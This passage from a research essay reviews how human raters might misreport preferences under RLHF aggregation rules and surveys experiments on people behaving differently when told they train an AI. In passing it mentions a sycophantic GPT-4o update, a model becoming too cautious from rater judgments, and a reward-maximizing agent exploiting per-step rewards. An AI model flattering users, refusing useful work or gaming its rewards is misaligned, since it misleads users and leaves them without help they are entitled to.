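2. Work out a range of uncertainty around each one.
3. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights.
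4. Choose the AI behavior that does best under the least favorable values within those ranges.

The key assumption is that the developer can adjust each feature of the AI's behavior independently. If so, the best behavior depends only on whether the median rater likes or dislikes each feature, and a rater can't change that in her favor by lying. Ana gained by misreporting because the AI could be more detailed only by being less warm. Real answers involve many such trade-offs. For example, a more detailed answer is usually longer.

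The method also needs many labels from each rater. To halve the limit on what a rater can gain by misreporting, she has to label four times as many comparisons. The guarantee on the AI's quality requires even more labels. If the number of raters doubles, each has to label about four times as many comparisons to keep one part of the error from growing. HelpSteer3-Preference has many raters and few judgments from each, which is nearly the opposite of what the method needs. A small permanent team would suit the method better.

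### When ordinary training already rewards honesty

*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) concludes, by contrast, that standard RLHF is already strategyproof under certain assumptions. The paper assumes that raters' values are again weighted sums of features, that the AI chooses between two answers to each query, and that the training queries have the same mix as the ones it will meet in use. It also assumes that raters are decisive, meaning that they always pick the answer they prefer.

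The fitted model then provably has the same overall effect on each rater as a lottery that, for each query, draws a rater at random and follows her choice. Honesty is a rater's best strategy in such a lottery, because her answer matters only if she is drawn, and in that case she wants the lottery to follow her real preference.

With the same five raters, the lottery picks A over B 60% of the time. If the two B supporters pretend to prefer C to A, the lottery starts picking C over A 40% of the time, which they hate, and B does no better against A. The fitted model spreads the change across the contests differently, so B improves against A, but the overall effect on each rater is the same as under the lottery, and the B supporters still end up worse off.

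The same false votes therefore help the rater under the Borda result but backfire here, because the developer uses the fitted scores differently. Siththaranjan and colleagues consider an AI that always gives the top-scoring answer, so a small change in the scores can make it choose B every time. Wojtowicz and colleagues consider an AI that keeps choosing answers in proportion to the raters' support. Actual RLHF is somewhere in between, since developers push the AI towards high scores but usually penalize it for moving too far from its starting point. Misreporting is likely to become more worthwhile the harder they push.

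Their result also holds if the lottery draws some raters more often than others. Honesty is still best for every rater, whether or not she knows her own weight. The one condition is that a rater's weight can't depend on her answers. Under this rule, a developer could tell a rater that she counts double without giving her a new reason to lie. Methods that calculate reliability from the labels, such as the one by Huang and colleagues, don't meet that condition.

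Like other strategyproof rules, the lottery can produce terrible results in the worst case, when a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority mildly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues looked for this pattern in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and the choices of 2,387 Community Alignment raters. They generally didn't find it, and the strategyproof rule lost only a limited fraction of the best achievable value. The size of the loss is uncertain because they had to use a simple model of people's choices to estimate how much they cared, but the results are still good evidence that the 1/k bound is too pessimistic as a forecast.

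### Weights that depend on past answers

A developer may want to give more weight to raters who have done well. If raters know this, they may change their answers to earn more weight. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, look for a formula under which raters earn the most weight by answering honestly.

In their model, a rater reports the probability that customers will prefer one answer to another. The developer later observes which one they preferred, and updates her weight:

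new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average squared error)

Here α sets how fast the weights change. Because the formula uses squared error, a rater who knows all of it still does best by reporting what she believes. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that customers will prefer A. If she reports 0.6, her expected squared error is 0.24. If she exaggerates to 0.8, it is 0.28, and if she reports certainty, it is 0.40.

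A formula that looks just as reasonable can have the opposite effect. In a longer follow-up, *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), Hao and Duan consider a rule that gives a rater full weight if her report is within 0.2 of the outcome, half weight if it is within 0.5, and none otherwise. A rater who believes the probability is 0.6 and reports it can expect a weight of 0.3. If she reports 0.8 or more, she can expect a weight of 0.6. Raters who were told about these cutoffs would learn to exaggerate.

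The follow-up also examines methods that estimate the right answer from the raters' own labels and reward whoever is closest to it. Hao and Duan prove that the common versions aren't truthful, because a rater can look reliable by siding with the majority. The method by Huang and colleagues has the same general structure. A rater who knew about it and wanted a high weight would have a reason to guess what her colleagues would say.

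Their formula avoids this by checking raters against an outcome they don't control, so it works only where such an outcome exists. The 2026 paper's main example is navigation, where road sensors eventually reveal whether there was a traffic jam, and Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdsourcing has no such check. The 2024 paper uses customers' reactions instead. That could work for some products, but it would give the most weight to the raters who are best at predicting what customers like, and OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update showed that developers shouldn't always want this.

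The formula may also be slow to work. Hao and Duan prove that the developer's total error exceeds that of the best single rater by at most an amount that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average excess per round approaches zero. With five raters and 100 rounds, their bound on that excess is about 0.27 per round. Always guessing 50% would give an error of only 0.25, so even after 100 rounds, or nearly two years at one round a week, the bound doesn't guarantee that the formula does better than ignoring the raters. The formula can do much better than its guarantee, though. In a simulation with randomly generated preferences, it sorted five raters by accuracy within 100 rounds.

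Hao and Duan (2024) assume that raters want influence for its own sake, and this assumption changes which rules discourage misreporting. Under the median rule, each rater in their model wants her own answer to be the one the developer uses, so all the raters converge on a common number that might be nobody's real opinion. If raters instead wanted the result to be as close as possible to their real opinions, the median rule would give them no reason to lie. A developer therefore can't call a rule strategyproof without saying what its raters want.

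### Who could actually do it?

These results all show that a rater could gain by misreporting under certain conditions. To manipulate an outcome deliberately, she needs a stake in it, knowledge of the rule, some idea of how others will answer, and enough power to change the result. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* treats raters as strategic once they understand the rule, but understanding the rule meets only one of these four conditions.

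#### A stake in the outcome

Most paid raters probably don't care much whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, because they get paid either way and the chatbot will be a small part of their lives. But some will care about particular subjects, such as abortion or a war in their own country. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that raters may be ideologically motivated, as well as strategic or inattentive, but doesn't estimate how many are.

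Hao and Duan's real-world examples of strategic reporting are weather forecasters who overstate the chance of rain to gain influence, and workers on Mechanical Turk who lie about their background to get better-paid tasks. Neither group was trying to steer an AI. Paid raters' most common stake is probably their own pay and standing. Whether payment rules can make them more honest is a separate question.

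Volunteers are different, since people who give up an evening to discuss how a chatbot should handle elections presumably care about the answer. Ordinary users have a stake too, but it mostly gives them a reason to be honest, because a user who wants shorter answers can reward short answers. Users with something to sell are the main worry. A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its products has far more to gain than any contractor, just as website owners have more to gain from Google's search guidelines than raters do.

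Telling raters how their judgments will be used in training can give them a stake in the outcome that they didn't have before. Katya didn't know whose chatbot she was rating, so she could hardly have tried to steer it.

#### Knowledge of the rule

How much disclosing the aggregation rule helps a manipulator depends on the rule. Anyone can guess that an extreme score moves an average more than a moderate one, so keeping the use of an average secret provides very little protection.

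Keeping the rule secret does more to prevent misreporting when the rule is unusual. Under NVIDIA's outlier rule, the obvious trick of giving an extreme score may get the rater's vote thrown out. Pretending to agree slightly with the majority does work, but few people would think of it without knowing the rule.

The veto in HelpSteer3-Preference is a clearer case. A rater who knew about it and expected the others to choose an answer she disliked could get the pair deleted on her own by misreporting. Although she couldn't make her favorite win, and NVIDIA would notice if she did this constantly, the company was probably wise not to explain the veto in its guidelines.

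#### An idea of how others will answer

Conitzer, Walsh and Xia (2011), in *Dominating Manipulations in Voting with Partial Information*, studied voters who know the rule but not the other votes. They looked for false votes that, given what the voter knows, could never give her a worse result than an honest vote and would sometimes give her a better one. If she knows nothing about the other votes, no such false vote exists under the Borda count or many other common rules.

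A rater who knows the counting rule but not how the others will vote can't be sure that misreporting will help her. In the earlier example, a rater who prefers B, then A, then C helped B by ranking A last. But suppose the other four raters all think B is the worst answer, and two of them prefer A to C while two prefer C to A. If she reports honestly, A wins by 7 points to 6. If she ranks A last, C wins by 7 to 6, and she gets the answer she likes least.

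A little information can change this. Conitzer and colleagues point out that under most rules, knowing who is currently winning doesn't make false votes safe, but under most scoring rules, knowing the current scores makes some of them safe. Their standard is also cautious, and a rater who can guess fairly well how her colleagues will judge may accept some risk. Most people can guess that well on familiar controversies.

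Laboratory elections suggest that manipulation depends on the kind of information voters have. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, ran Borda elections and found surprisingly little manipulation, even by people who knew what the others preferred. It rose significantly when they could also see how the others had voted. But Bassi (2015), in *Voting systems and strategic manipulation*, compared Borda with two other rules and found that it produced both the fewest sincere votes and the fewest votes that were the voter's best response. People in her experiment often misreported their preferences, but not in the way that would have helped them most. A developer could therefore get distorted data even from raters who gain nothing by distorting it.

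Raters in a small team can learn one another's tastes, and a vendor that regularly tells a rater when she has disagreed with the majority gradually teaches her how the majority thinks. Showing raters a running tally would also reveal how others judge, but explaining the aggregation rule would not.

#### Enough power to change the result

If everybody labels equally, each of InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors supplies about 2.5% of the data, and each of the more than 6,400 raters behind HelpSteer3-Preference supplies less than 0.02%. A HelpSteer3-Preference rater can change the result for a pair that only three to five people judge, but this has almost no effect on a model trained on many thousands of pairs. The exceptions are narrow subjects. If only two raters on a project can read Icelandic, each has a great deal of influence over the chatbot's Icelandic.

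Raters can also misreport together. In the Borda example, one B supporter acting alone could only force a tie, but both acting together could make B win. Contractors who share a chat room could organize this, and users could do it on a much larger scale, since a campaign or a company with many accounts can produce thousands of clicks. If the developer discloses the rule, such a group knows how to instruct its members.

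Telling a rater her weight doesn't change her influence on the result, but it lets her judge whether manipulation is worth the effort. Most contractors on a large project would learn that it isn't. Volunteers on a small public panel, by contrast, care about the outcome, hear each other's views before they vote, and may each count for several percent of the result. If they also know the counting rule, they have everything they need to manipulate the result.

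## Do people answer differently when told that their answers train an AI?

In the experiments closest to this question, people answered differently. Depending on what the researchers told them, they gave up money, became more selfish or clicked "like" more often. It is less clear that they were trying to steer the AI. None of the experiments used working raters. Two teams had people divide small sums of money, and a third had them listen to music.

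### Giving up money to train an AI

In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split $10, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If she rejects it, neither gets anything. People tend to reject offers below about 30% of the total, though a responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero.

In *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023) had 213 people play as responders online. Each saw 24 offers of $1 to $6, half from an AI and half from another person. The researchers told 110 participants, chosen at random, that their responses would train an AI and that they would meet this AI in a follow-up session. This group also saw a picture of a webcam with the words "Offer used to train AI" in every round. The other 103 were told nothing about training.

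The people who were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers ($3 or less) but treated offers of $4 or more like everyone else did. The paper shows the acceptance rates only in charts, but its test statistics imply a gap of roughly 0.36 standard deviations on the unfair offers, a small to medium effect by the usual conventions.

The researchers picked one round at random and paid each person 5% of their earnings from it. If all the amounts came up equally often, rejecting every unfair offer cost a person only about five cents on average. Rejecting offers could also have raised their later earnings by teaching the AI to make better ones, and the follow-up session would pay 15%.

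A second experiment tested this explanation. Treiman and colleagues told 127 people that they would encounter the AI they trained, told 107 that only other participants would encounter it, and told 101 nothing about training an AI. Both training groups rejected more unfair offers than the uninformed group did, by roughly 0.6 and 0.7 standard deviations. The two training groups didn't differ significantly from each other. Both also rejected more of the fair offers, mainly those of $4. People were apparently willing to lose a little money to train an AI that only other people would encounter.

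Participants may still have hoped that the strangers would do the same for them, as Treiman and colleagues acknowledge. The webcam is another problem, because it reminded people that somebody was watching and the uninformed group never saw it. Some people may act on principle more when they feel watched, whether or not an AI is learning from them.

The researchers also left participants to guess how the AI would learn. The effect of a rejection depends on the AI's goal. An AI trained to maximize its own earnings would learn that low offers fail, but one trained to minimize people's earnings would learn that they work, because a responder who rejects an offer gets nothing. Treiman and colleagues expect that people who knew the AI's goal would adapt to it.

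### Calculation, intuition or habit?

Treiman, Ho and Kool reported the same shift across five experiments in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (2024). They then invited participants to play again and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. People who had trained an AI the first time still rejected more unfair offers. The researchers concluded that the new behavior had become a habit.

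If the same thing happens to raters, a developer can't undo the effect of a disclosure by telling them that the next job is different. An InstructGPT contractor who had learned to answer as a teacher when labeling training data might have kept doing so in the evaluations.

The team didn't ask participants about their motives. In *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, an article from the researchers' university, WashU, Kool suggested that people may not have been thinking about the future. The experiment may just have brought out their natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

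Treiman, Ho and Kool tested this in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (2025) by changing what the AI would learn. In three experiments, people trained an AI to respond to offers that they or other participants would later make. Suppose a participant is offered $2 out of $10. If she accepts, she earns money now and teaches the AI to accept low offers. When she later makes it an offer, she can propose $2 and keep $8. A person who wanted to earn as much as possible would therefore accept.

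Participants rejected unfair offers anyway, which Treiman and colleagues take as a sign that people relied on intuition. That is reasonable, though some might sincerely want an AI to refuse bad deals. If participants did rely on intuition, a strategyproof training method wouldn't have prevented the shift, because they were not pursuing a benefit.

Disclosure also has no effect on people who don't read it. In *Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), some participants could choose whether to let their data train an AI and whether to read about how the data would be used. Most agreed, and most didn't read the information. Those who agreed without reading behaved much like people who knew nothing about the training, while those who read it rejected more unfair offers. In a second experiment, a detailed disclosure had about the same effect as a brief one, and people spent about as long reading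 it.

The researchers conclude that disclosure changes the data only when people engage with it. But people chose whether to read the disclosure, so those who did may already have cared more about fairness. Still, the result fits the 2023 experiments, where a reminder in every round was hard to miss. A line about model training may have very little effect in a vendor's consent form but much more next to every task. If only some raters on a project read it, the developer gets a mixture of two kinds of answers and can't easily tell them apart.

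### What happens when each person counts for less

*Artificial intelligence, distributional fairness, and pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2025) comes closest to testing what would happen if developers told raters their weights. All participants knew they were training an AI. The researchers varied each participant's pivotality, which is how much one person's choices could change what the AI did.

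The working-paper version, *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022), describes the design in detail. Students from a Frankfurt laboratory's volunteer pool took part online, in pairs, in the summer of 2020. Both members of each pair first earned points by searching for number sequences, a task meant to make them feel entitled to a share. One member, the "dictator", then chose 30 times between a selfish and an altruistic way of dividing points, while the other, the receiver, had no say. The selfish option always gave the dictator at least as much as the altruistic one.

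A machine-learning program then used the choices to predict what the dictator would do in a 31st round, and carried out its prediction. This round made up half of the total payoff, and participants earned about €14 on average. There were four groups:

| Group | Dictators | Her share of the AI's training data | Whose payoffs that AI decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Pivotality | 34 | 100% | Her own pair's |
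| Shared Pivotality | 34 | 50% | Her own pair's and another pair's |
| No Pivotality | 29 | 1% | Her own pair's |
| Full Pivotality-Others | 30 | 100% | Another pair's only |

Dictators who supplied 50% or 1% of the data behaved significantly more selfishly than those who supplied all of it. They were more likely to take extra points for themselves when this left the receiver with fewer.

The researchers also estimated how much the dictators cared about the receivers, using a simple model:

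value of an option = (1 − w) × dictator's payoff + w × receiver's payoff

Here w is the weight the dictator puts on the receiver's payoff. It can differ depending on whether she is ahead or behind, and it is negative if she envies the receiver. As a made-up example, suppose she can choose 700 points for herself and 300 for the receiver, or 650 and 550. If w is 0.3, the options are worth 580 and 620 to her, so she chooses the generous one. If w is 0.1, they are worth 660 and 640, so she chooses the selfish one. In the experiment, the estimated values of w fell significantly when pivotality fell.

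#### Why the researchers rule out changed incentives

When a dictator's share of the data shrinks, her choices have less effect on how the AI treats other people, but also on her own earnings in the last round. She might therefore become more selfish simply because she has less to gain from training the AI well and takes more points now to make up for it.

The Full Pivotality-Others group separates these explanations. A dictator in this group couldn't influence her own last-round payoff, so her incentives were almost the same as those of a dictator who supplied 1% of the data. But she alone determined how the AI treated another pair. She behaved like the dictators in the Full Pivotality group, whereas she should have behaved like the dictators with 1% if incentives explained the selfishness. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that people with less influence felt less responsible, and that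 the other contributors gave them an excuse.

The design is clever and I think the conclusion is probably right, but the groups were small. The researchers chose their size to detect medium effects, so the lack of a significant difference between the groups of 34 and 30 people is weak evidence that they behaved alike. The better evidence is that dictators who trained an AI for another pair were significantly less selfish than those with diluted influence.

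#### From shares of data to raters' weights

A share of 50% was already low enough to make people more selfish. Raters' shares are usually far smaller, about 2.5% on InstructGPT and under 0.02% on HelpSteer3-Preference. We can't tell from the experiment whether people behave differently at these two levels, because 1% was the only small share it tested.

It also compared people who knew they had a large share with people who knew they had a small one, but a developer has to choose between telling a rater her weight and leaving her to guess. A contractor who assumes she is one of thousands might feel more responsible if she learns she is one of 40. The same disclosure could discourage someone who had thought her judgment was decisive.

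Raters can seldom take money from the people who will use the model. Their closest equivalent to the selfish option is probably saving effort, for example by skimming a long answer instead of checking it. A rater who learns that her vote hardly counts may find this easier to excuse. This is a plausible extension of the result, but Klockmann and colleagues measured generosity, not how carefully people work.

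Dictators whose own choices affected another pair tended to be more selfish if they thought that others had trained the AI selfishly. In the group with 1%, these beliefs made no difference. The finding is only a correlation, but it suggests that telling influential raters how their colleagues judge could change their answers, even if they don't use the information to manipulate the result.

#### Does it help to mention the people affected?

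Telling raters whom the AI will affect may not restore their sense of responsibility. In a companion experiment, reported in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) told some dictators that their choices would also train an AI for a future pair of participants. This didn't change their choices, and neither did giving them a later payment that depended on the future pair's earnings.

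Dictators chose fairer divisions more often when the researchers combined this payment with a 50% chance that the AI's decision would swap the payoffs of dictator and receiver. With the swap, a dictator who had taught the AI to be selfish could receive the smaller share herself. The increase in fair choices was larger than a wish to maximize their own expected earnings could explain.

This seems to conflict with the ultimatum experiments, where people gave up money to train an AI for strangers, but the comparison groups differed. Treiman and colleagues compared these people with participants who didn't know about any AI training. In the companion experiment, everyone already knew they were training an AI for their own pair, and the future pair was an extra detail. Most working raters also know they are training an AI, so telling them about the people it will serve may have little effect.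 Reminding them that they might use the model themselves could work better.

### Telling listeners what an algorithm notices

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) built a music player to test whether people act differently depending on which parts of their behavior an AI would use. None of the money experiments varied this. They recruited 750 people and analyzed 657, after excluding those with technical problems, failed attention checks or extreme results. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. The player chose songs at random regardless of what people did, so differences between the groups must have come from the instructions.

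The researchers told half of the participants that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. They told the other half that the study was about what music the general population likes. Before the second session, they also told each participant one of three things. Some learned that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, and others that it would give more to dwell time, meaning how long they spent on each song. The rest were told only to behave as they would on a service such as Spotify.

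People who thought likes and dislikes were important used them on 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought dwell time was important. The average for the group without this information was roughly in the middle.

Dwell time changed less. People told about it didn't spend significantly more or less time per song on average. They may have stayed longer on some songs and left others sooner, as one would expect if they were trying to show the algorithm what they liked, but this wasn't statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

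The promise of recommendations led people to give 3.6 more likes and dislikes, skip three more songs within the first five seconds, and click the player's other controls 6.9 more times. They also spent nearly a fifth less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening pleasure to supply more feedback.

#### Could people have been following hints?

Participants might have changed their behavior because they guessed what the researchers wanted to see, which psychologists call a demand effect. Cen and colleagues didn't run a separate experiment to test for this, but they looked for changes that such guesses would be unlikely to produce.

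The best evidence comes from promising people recommendations. Each person saw only one description of the study's purpose, so they couldn't easily guess what the researchers were comparing. Clicks on the player's controls increased even though the descriptions didn't mention them. Activity also increased among people who had no information about which actions the algorithm tracked.

Cen and colleagues also point out that people who were told about dwell time gave fewer likes and dislikes, although their instruction didn't mention these. I find this less convincing, because someone who is thinking about dwell time may just forget to use the like button. The third piece of evidence is that the promise of recommendations led participants under 35 to make many more fast skips, while older participants hardly did. A hint from the researchers should have pushed both groups in a similar direction.

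So demand effects probably can't explain everything. But it's also doubtful that people adapted to the algorithm to get better recommendations. If they had, the information about likes should have mattered more to the people who expected recommendations, since the others had nothing to gain. Cen and colleagues found no strong evidence of such a difference, which they call surprising.

The researchers suggest people already assume that likes matter most, so those who wanted good recommendations gave more likes regardless of the instructions. People without the promise may also have acted out of habit, because they try to influence the music services they normally use. A simpler explanation is that many participants gave the kind of feedback the researchers had described as useful. A rater with no interest in the outcome might do the same.

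#### What people do on their own accounts

Cen and colleagues also asked participants whether they try to "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them. About 47% clearly described doing so. This figure is rough because the researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the results varied widely between sessions.

One participant said they hated a song by the band Blink-182 during the experiment but gave it a thumbs-up to hear similar bands. Others said they avoid liking songs they enjoy because they don't want too many similar ones, or open links in a private window so that the algorithm won't register the clicks.

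These tactics may be a bigger burden for people with unusual tastes. In a theoretical model by Haupt and colleagues (2023), strategic users exaggerate how they differ from people with other tastes, and Cen and colleagues note that this particularly affects minorities. For example, suppose most people who like a certain hit want more chart music. A jazz fan who enjoys the hit may have to skip it so that the algorithm doesn't classify her as a chart music fan, while an actual chart music fan can click on what she likes.

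### Are changed answers worse answers?

Whether a changed answer is worse depends on what the developer wants to learn from it. The listener who gave Blink-182 a thumbs-up didn't enjoy the song but was telling the service what to play next. That rating would help a service recommend bands, but it would make an estimate of the song's popularity less accurate.

The same is true of the ultimatum game. Treiman and colleagues present it as a problem for developers that people's behavior during training doesn't necessarily match their baseline preferences. But the two groups may have been answering different questions. The uninformed players were deciding whether they wanted $2, while the players who knew they were training an AI may have been deciding whether it should offer people $2. Somebody can take the money and still think the offer is unfair, just as a person can enjoy flattery and not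 want a chatbot to flatter everyone.

Answers from people who don't know they are training an AI are better for predicting which offers people will accept. But a developer that wants the public to decide how an AI should divide money, as in the authority role, should prefer answers from people who know they are deciding this.

However, there is good reason to doubt that the changed answers were a considered view. People who rejected low offers because they had thought about how an AI should behave would have had no reason to continue after the training ended, but many did. The 2025 experiments also suggest that people were acting on intuition. The first session may have persuaded some of them to insist on fairness in general, but habit is the simpler explanation. A developer that wants considered views probably has to ask for reasons or give people time to discuss the question, rather than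 assume that the words "used to train AI" will produce such views.

A developer can't get neutral answers by saying nothing, either. Listeners who had no information about the algorithm gave more likes and dislikes than those who thought it was tracking dwell time. Cen and colleagues infer that the uninformed listeners already believed likes were important and acted on that belief. Raters who aren't told how their judgments will be used can also make assumptions, which may differ from rater to rater. Explaining the use at least gives them all the same assumption.

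The neutral answer is even harder to identify in Klockmann and colleagues' experiment. Dictators who supply all the training data are more generous than those who supply 1%, but neither choice is obviously their true preference. The researchers favor giving machines explicit ethical guidelines over adding up the preferences people reveal in their choices. For a chatbot, that would mean relying more on written policy and less on raters' votes, which would reduce the problem but still require someone to write the policy.

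None of these studies established whether the AI turned out better. Cen and colleagues leave open whether users get better recommendations by trying to influence the algorithm, and there is no agreed standard for how generous an AI should be. With chatbot answers, telling raters that they are training the model could make it better or worse. A rater who imagines herself as a user with a weak business plan might prefer the encouraging reply, but if she thinks about the model advising thousands of people, she might choose the frank one, which would probably be an improvement. The same thought might lead her to mark down a useful answer about medication because some stranger could misuse it, and the model would then become too cautious.

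### From games and songs to chatbot answers

The ultimatum experiments are more informative about a chatbot's users than about its paid raters. They compare people who know they are training an AI with people who don't. Most raters already know, but a user may not have thought about it. If a message beside the thumbs-up button told her that her click would train the model, she might start judging answers by what the model should learn instead of by how well they served her.

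The music experiment is also closest to this kind of feedback, although its participants expected recommendations for themselves. A user who believes that her clicks adjust only her own assistant can follow her own taste, but she might hesitate if she knows that they train a model for everybody. Developers that use such clicks should therefore tell users which is true.

Paid raters have less freedom to change their answers because they usually work from written criteria. Nobody told the ultimatum players what counted as a fair offer, but NVIDIA told its raters to put correctness above clarity. I see little reason for a rater to judge a wrong date differently after learning that her judgment will train a model. I expect larger changes in judgments about tone, politics and possible harm, and in projects such as Community Alignment that ask raters for their own opinions.

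Changing an answer also costs raters and ultimatum players different amounts. A player lost a few cents, while a rater on flat pay loses nothing, so the effect could be larger for raters. But if a vendor penalizes raters who disagree with their colleagues, changing an answer can cost a rater much more than it cost any player. Treiman and colleagues note that people accept unfair offers more often when more money is at stake, so raters may be less willing to act on principle when their jobs depend on their answers.

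Raters also work for much longer than the participants in these experiments, who spent six minutes on the ultimatum game or about 45 minutes on a session of the dictator game. Over several months, a rater could stop noticing a reminder that she is training an AI, or she could fall more deeply into the habit that Treiman and colleagues found. She would also see many more examples of how the model behaves, and could form her own theory about what it learns from her.

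## Can knowing how answers are read make them better?

An honest rater can still teach a model the wrong lesson if the training algorithm interprets her choice differently than she meant it. Telling raters how their judgments will be used could improve the data by preventing such misunderstandings.

Any method that learns from comparisons needs a preference model, which is an assumption about how people choose. The Bradley-Terry formula is part of such a model, but the developer still has to decide what its scores measure. That decision makes little difference when raters compare single chatbot answers, but it matters when they compare parts of a longer task, because they can judge either what has happened so far or how well things are going.

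In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) studied both kinds of judgment with a computer game in which a van drives across a grid to a destination. Under the partial return model, people prefer the path on which the van collected more points. Under the regret model, they prefer the path on which it lost fewer points compared with the best moves available.

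Suppose the van loses one point for each move, earns one point for each coin, and earns 50 for reaching the destination. (The point values are from the paper, but the paths are made up.) The destination is five moves away, and the van can collect each coin only once. On path A, it makes three moves away from the destination and picks up a coin each time. On path B, it makes three moves towards the destination and finds no coins.

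| | Path A | Path B |
|---|---|---|
| Points so far (partial return) | 0 | −3 |
| Most points it can still earn | 42 | 48 |
| Best possible final score | 42 | 45 |
| Regret (45 minus the best possible final score) | 3 | 0 |

A has the higher partial return, but B has the lower regret. If we put these gaps into the same formula as before, the partial return model predicts a 95% chance that a rater picks A, and the regret model predicts 5%.

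Suppose a rater picks B because the van is nearly there, and the developer's algorithm uses partial return. Both paths have three moves, so the only difference in points comes from the coins. The algorithm will infer that coins are bad, and more honest answers like hers would strengthen that mistake.

### Three ways to bring raters and the algorithm together

Partial return is the more common assumption, but people seem to think more in terms of regret. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to move people's choices towards each model in turn. Because they had first taught everyone the game and its point values, they knew which choices each model predicted. The learning algorithm saw only the choices people made.

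In one experiment, researchers showed 39 people each path's points so far, showed 43 its regret, and showed 42 neither. They didn't tell anyone to use these numbers. Developers couldn't do this in practice because they would already need to know the values they are trying to learn.

In another experiment, researchers trained people to follow one of the models, with ten people in each group. Participants learned to calculate the relevant number, worked through an example, and practiced on pairs of paths with feedback. Each then judged 50 new pairs. A follow-up used the same training but had people judge paths in a different game, with a spaceship and new point values.

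The simplest experiment changed only the question, with nine people in each group. The control group saw "Which path do you prefer?" The others saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to favor partial return, or "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to favor regret.

The table gives the share of choices that matched each model, first in the control group and then in the group the researchers tried to steer towards that model.

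| What the researchers changed | People per group | Match with partial return | Match with regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the numbers | 39–43 | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
| Trained people, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Trained people, new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Changed the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

Showing the numbers seems to have had a large effect, but the groups didn't judge the same mix of paths. Pairs in which one path ended early made up 46% of the partial return group's judgments but only 21% of the control group's. The later experiments fixed this by giving every group the same pairs.

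The effect of training is also less impressive than it looks, because the researchers changed the question for the trained groups as well as training them. People trained in partial return had to say which path had "the highest score so far", while the control group said which path they preferred. The trained group was doing a calculation, and got about three quarters of its answers right.

Training in regret didn't carry over to the new game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that learning a difficult rule and then a second game tired people out. Participants trained in regret found it harder to focus than those trained in partial return, but they rated the difficulty only 2.4 on average, on a scale from 1 ("very easy") to 7 ("very difficult"). The researchers' other explanation is more convincing. The control group's choices already matched regret 73% of the time, which left less room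 for improvement.

Changing the question worked for partial return but not for regret. In a further test, the researchers added tunnels that sent the van to a random place, so a good decision could turn out badly. They asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?", hoping people would consider where the van had ended up, even if it got there by luck. Instead, the question moved choices significantly towards regret, which ignores luck. A developer that rewords a question should therefore test how raters understand it.

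#### Did the algorithm learn better?

The researchers also trained the algorithm on each group's choices and measured how often the resulting van drove almost as well as possible. In most of the experiments, the van did so more often when the choices came from the group the researchers had tried to influence. Those experiments included the new game, where training in regret hadn't changed how well the choices matched the model. The researchers judged these results from charts instead of using a statistical test, so the smaller improvements may not be real.

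Training people in partial return in the original game was the clear failure. Their choices fit the assumption well, but the algorithm learned poorly from them, probably because most of the paths were equally long. Adding two points to every move would add six to both paths in a three-move pair without changing the comparison. But the van might then drive around forever instead of going to its destination. Only pairs in which one path ends early can rule this out, and the researchers think their random selection included too few useful ones. So raters can follow the algorithm's assumption closely and still not provide the information it needs.

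These groups were small, and the statistical tests treated each judgment, rather than each person, as a separate data point, so a few unusual participants could have affected the results. In the question experiment, the researchers also excluded and replaced 33 of 60 people, mostly for failing checks of understanding or attention. I trust the exact percentages less than the finding that people's choices can shift towards partial return.

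Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues expect their approach to be most useful for training language models on longer tasks. Suppose a rater compares the first hour of two attempts to fix a program. One attempt has made an error message disappear with a crude patch, and the other has found the cause but fixed nothing yet. The first may score better on partial return and the second on regret. A rater asked only "Which is better?" has to guess which measure the developer wants.

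Regret may be the better standard here, but it requires the rater to know how well the rest of the job could go. She can work that out in the van game by counting squares, but with real software she may have to speculate. OpenAI dropped its "potentially harmful" label because it required this kind of speculation.

### When praise means something else

The same misunderstanding can occur when people reward individual actions. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) asked people to teach virtual dogs to follow a path to a house without entering the garden. Participants could respond to each step with anything from a mild shock to a few treats.

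People tended to reward each step along the path. This works if the dog treats a reward as information about which step was right. But a dog that wants as many rewards as possible can keep walking back and forth along the path and never enter the house. In the first experiment, 36 of 39 participants gave feedback that such a dog could exploit this way.

They also meant different things by a reward. Fifteen of them mainly rewarded correct steps. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even in the wrong direction, as if to tell the dog that it was allowed to be there. An algorithm that treats every reward the same way will misinterpret the rewards from one of these groups.

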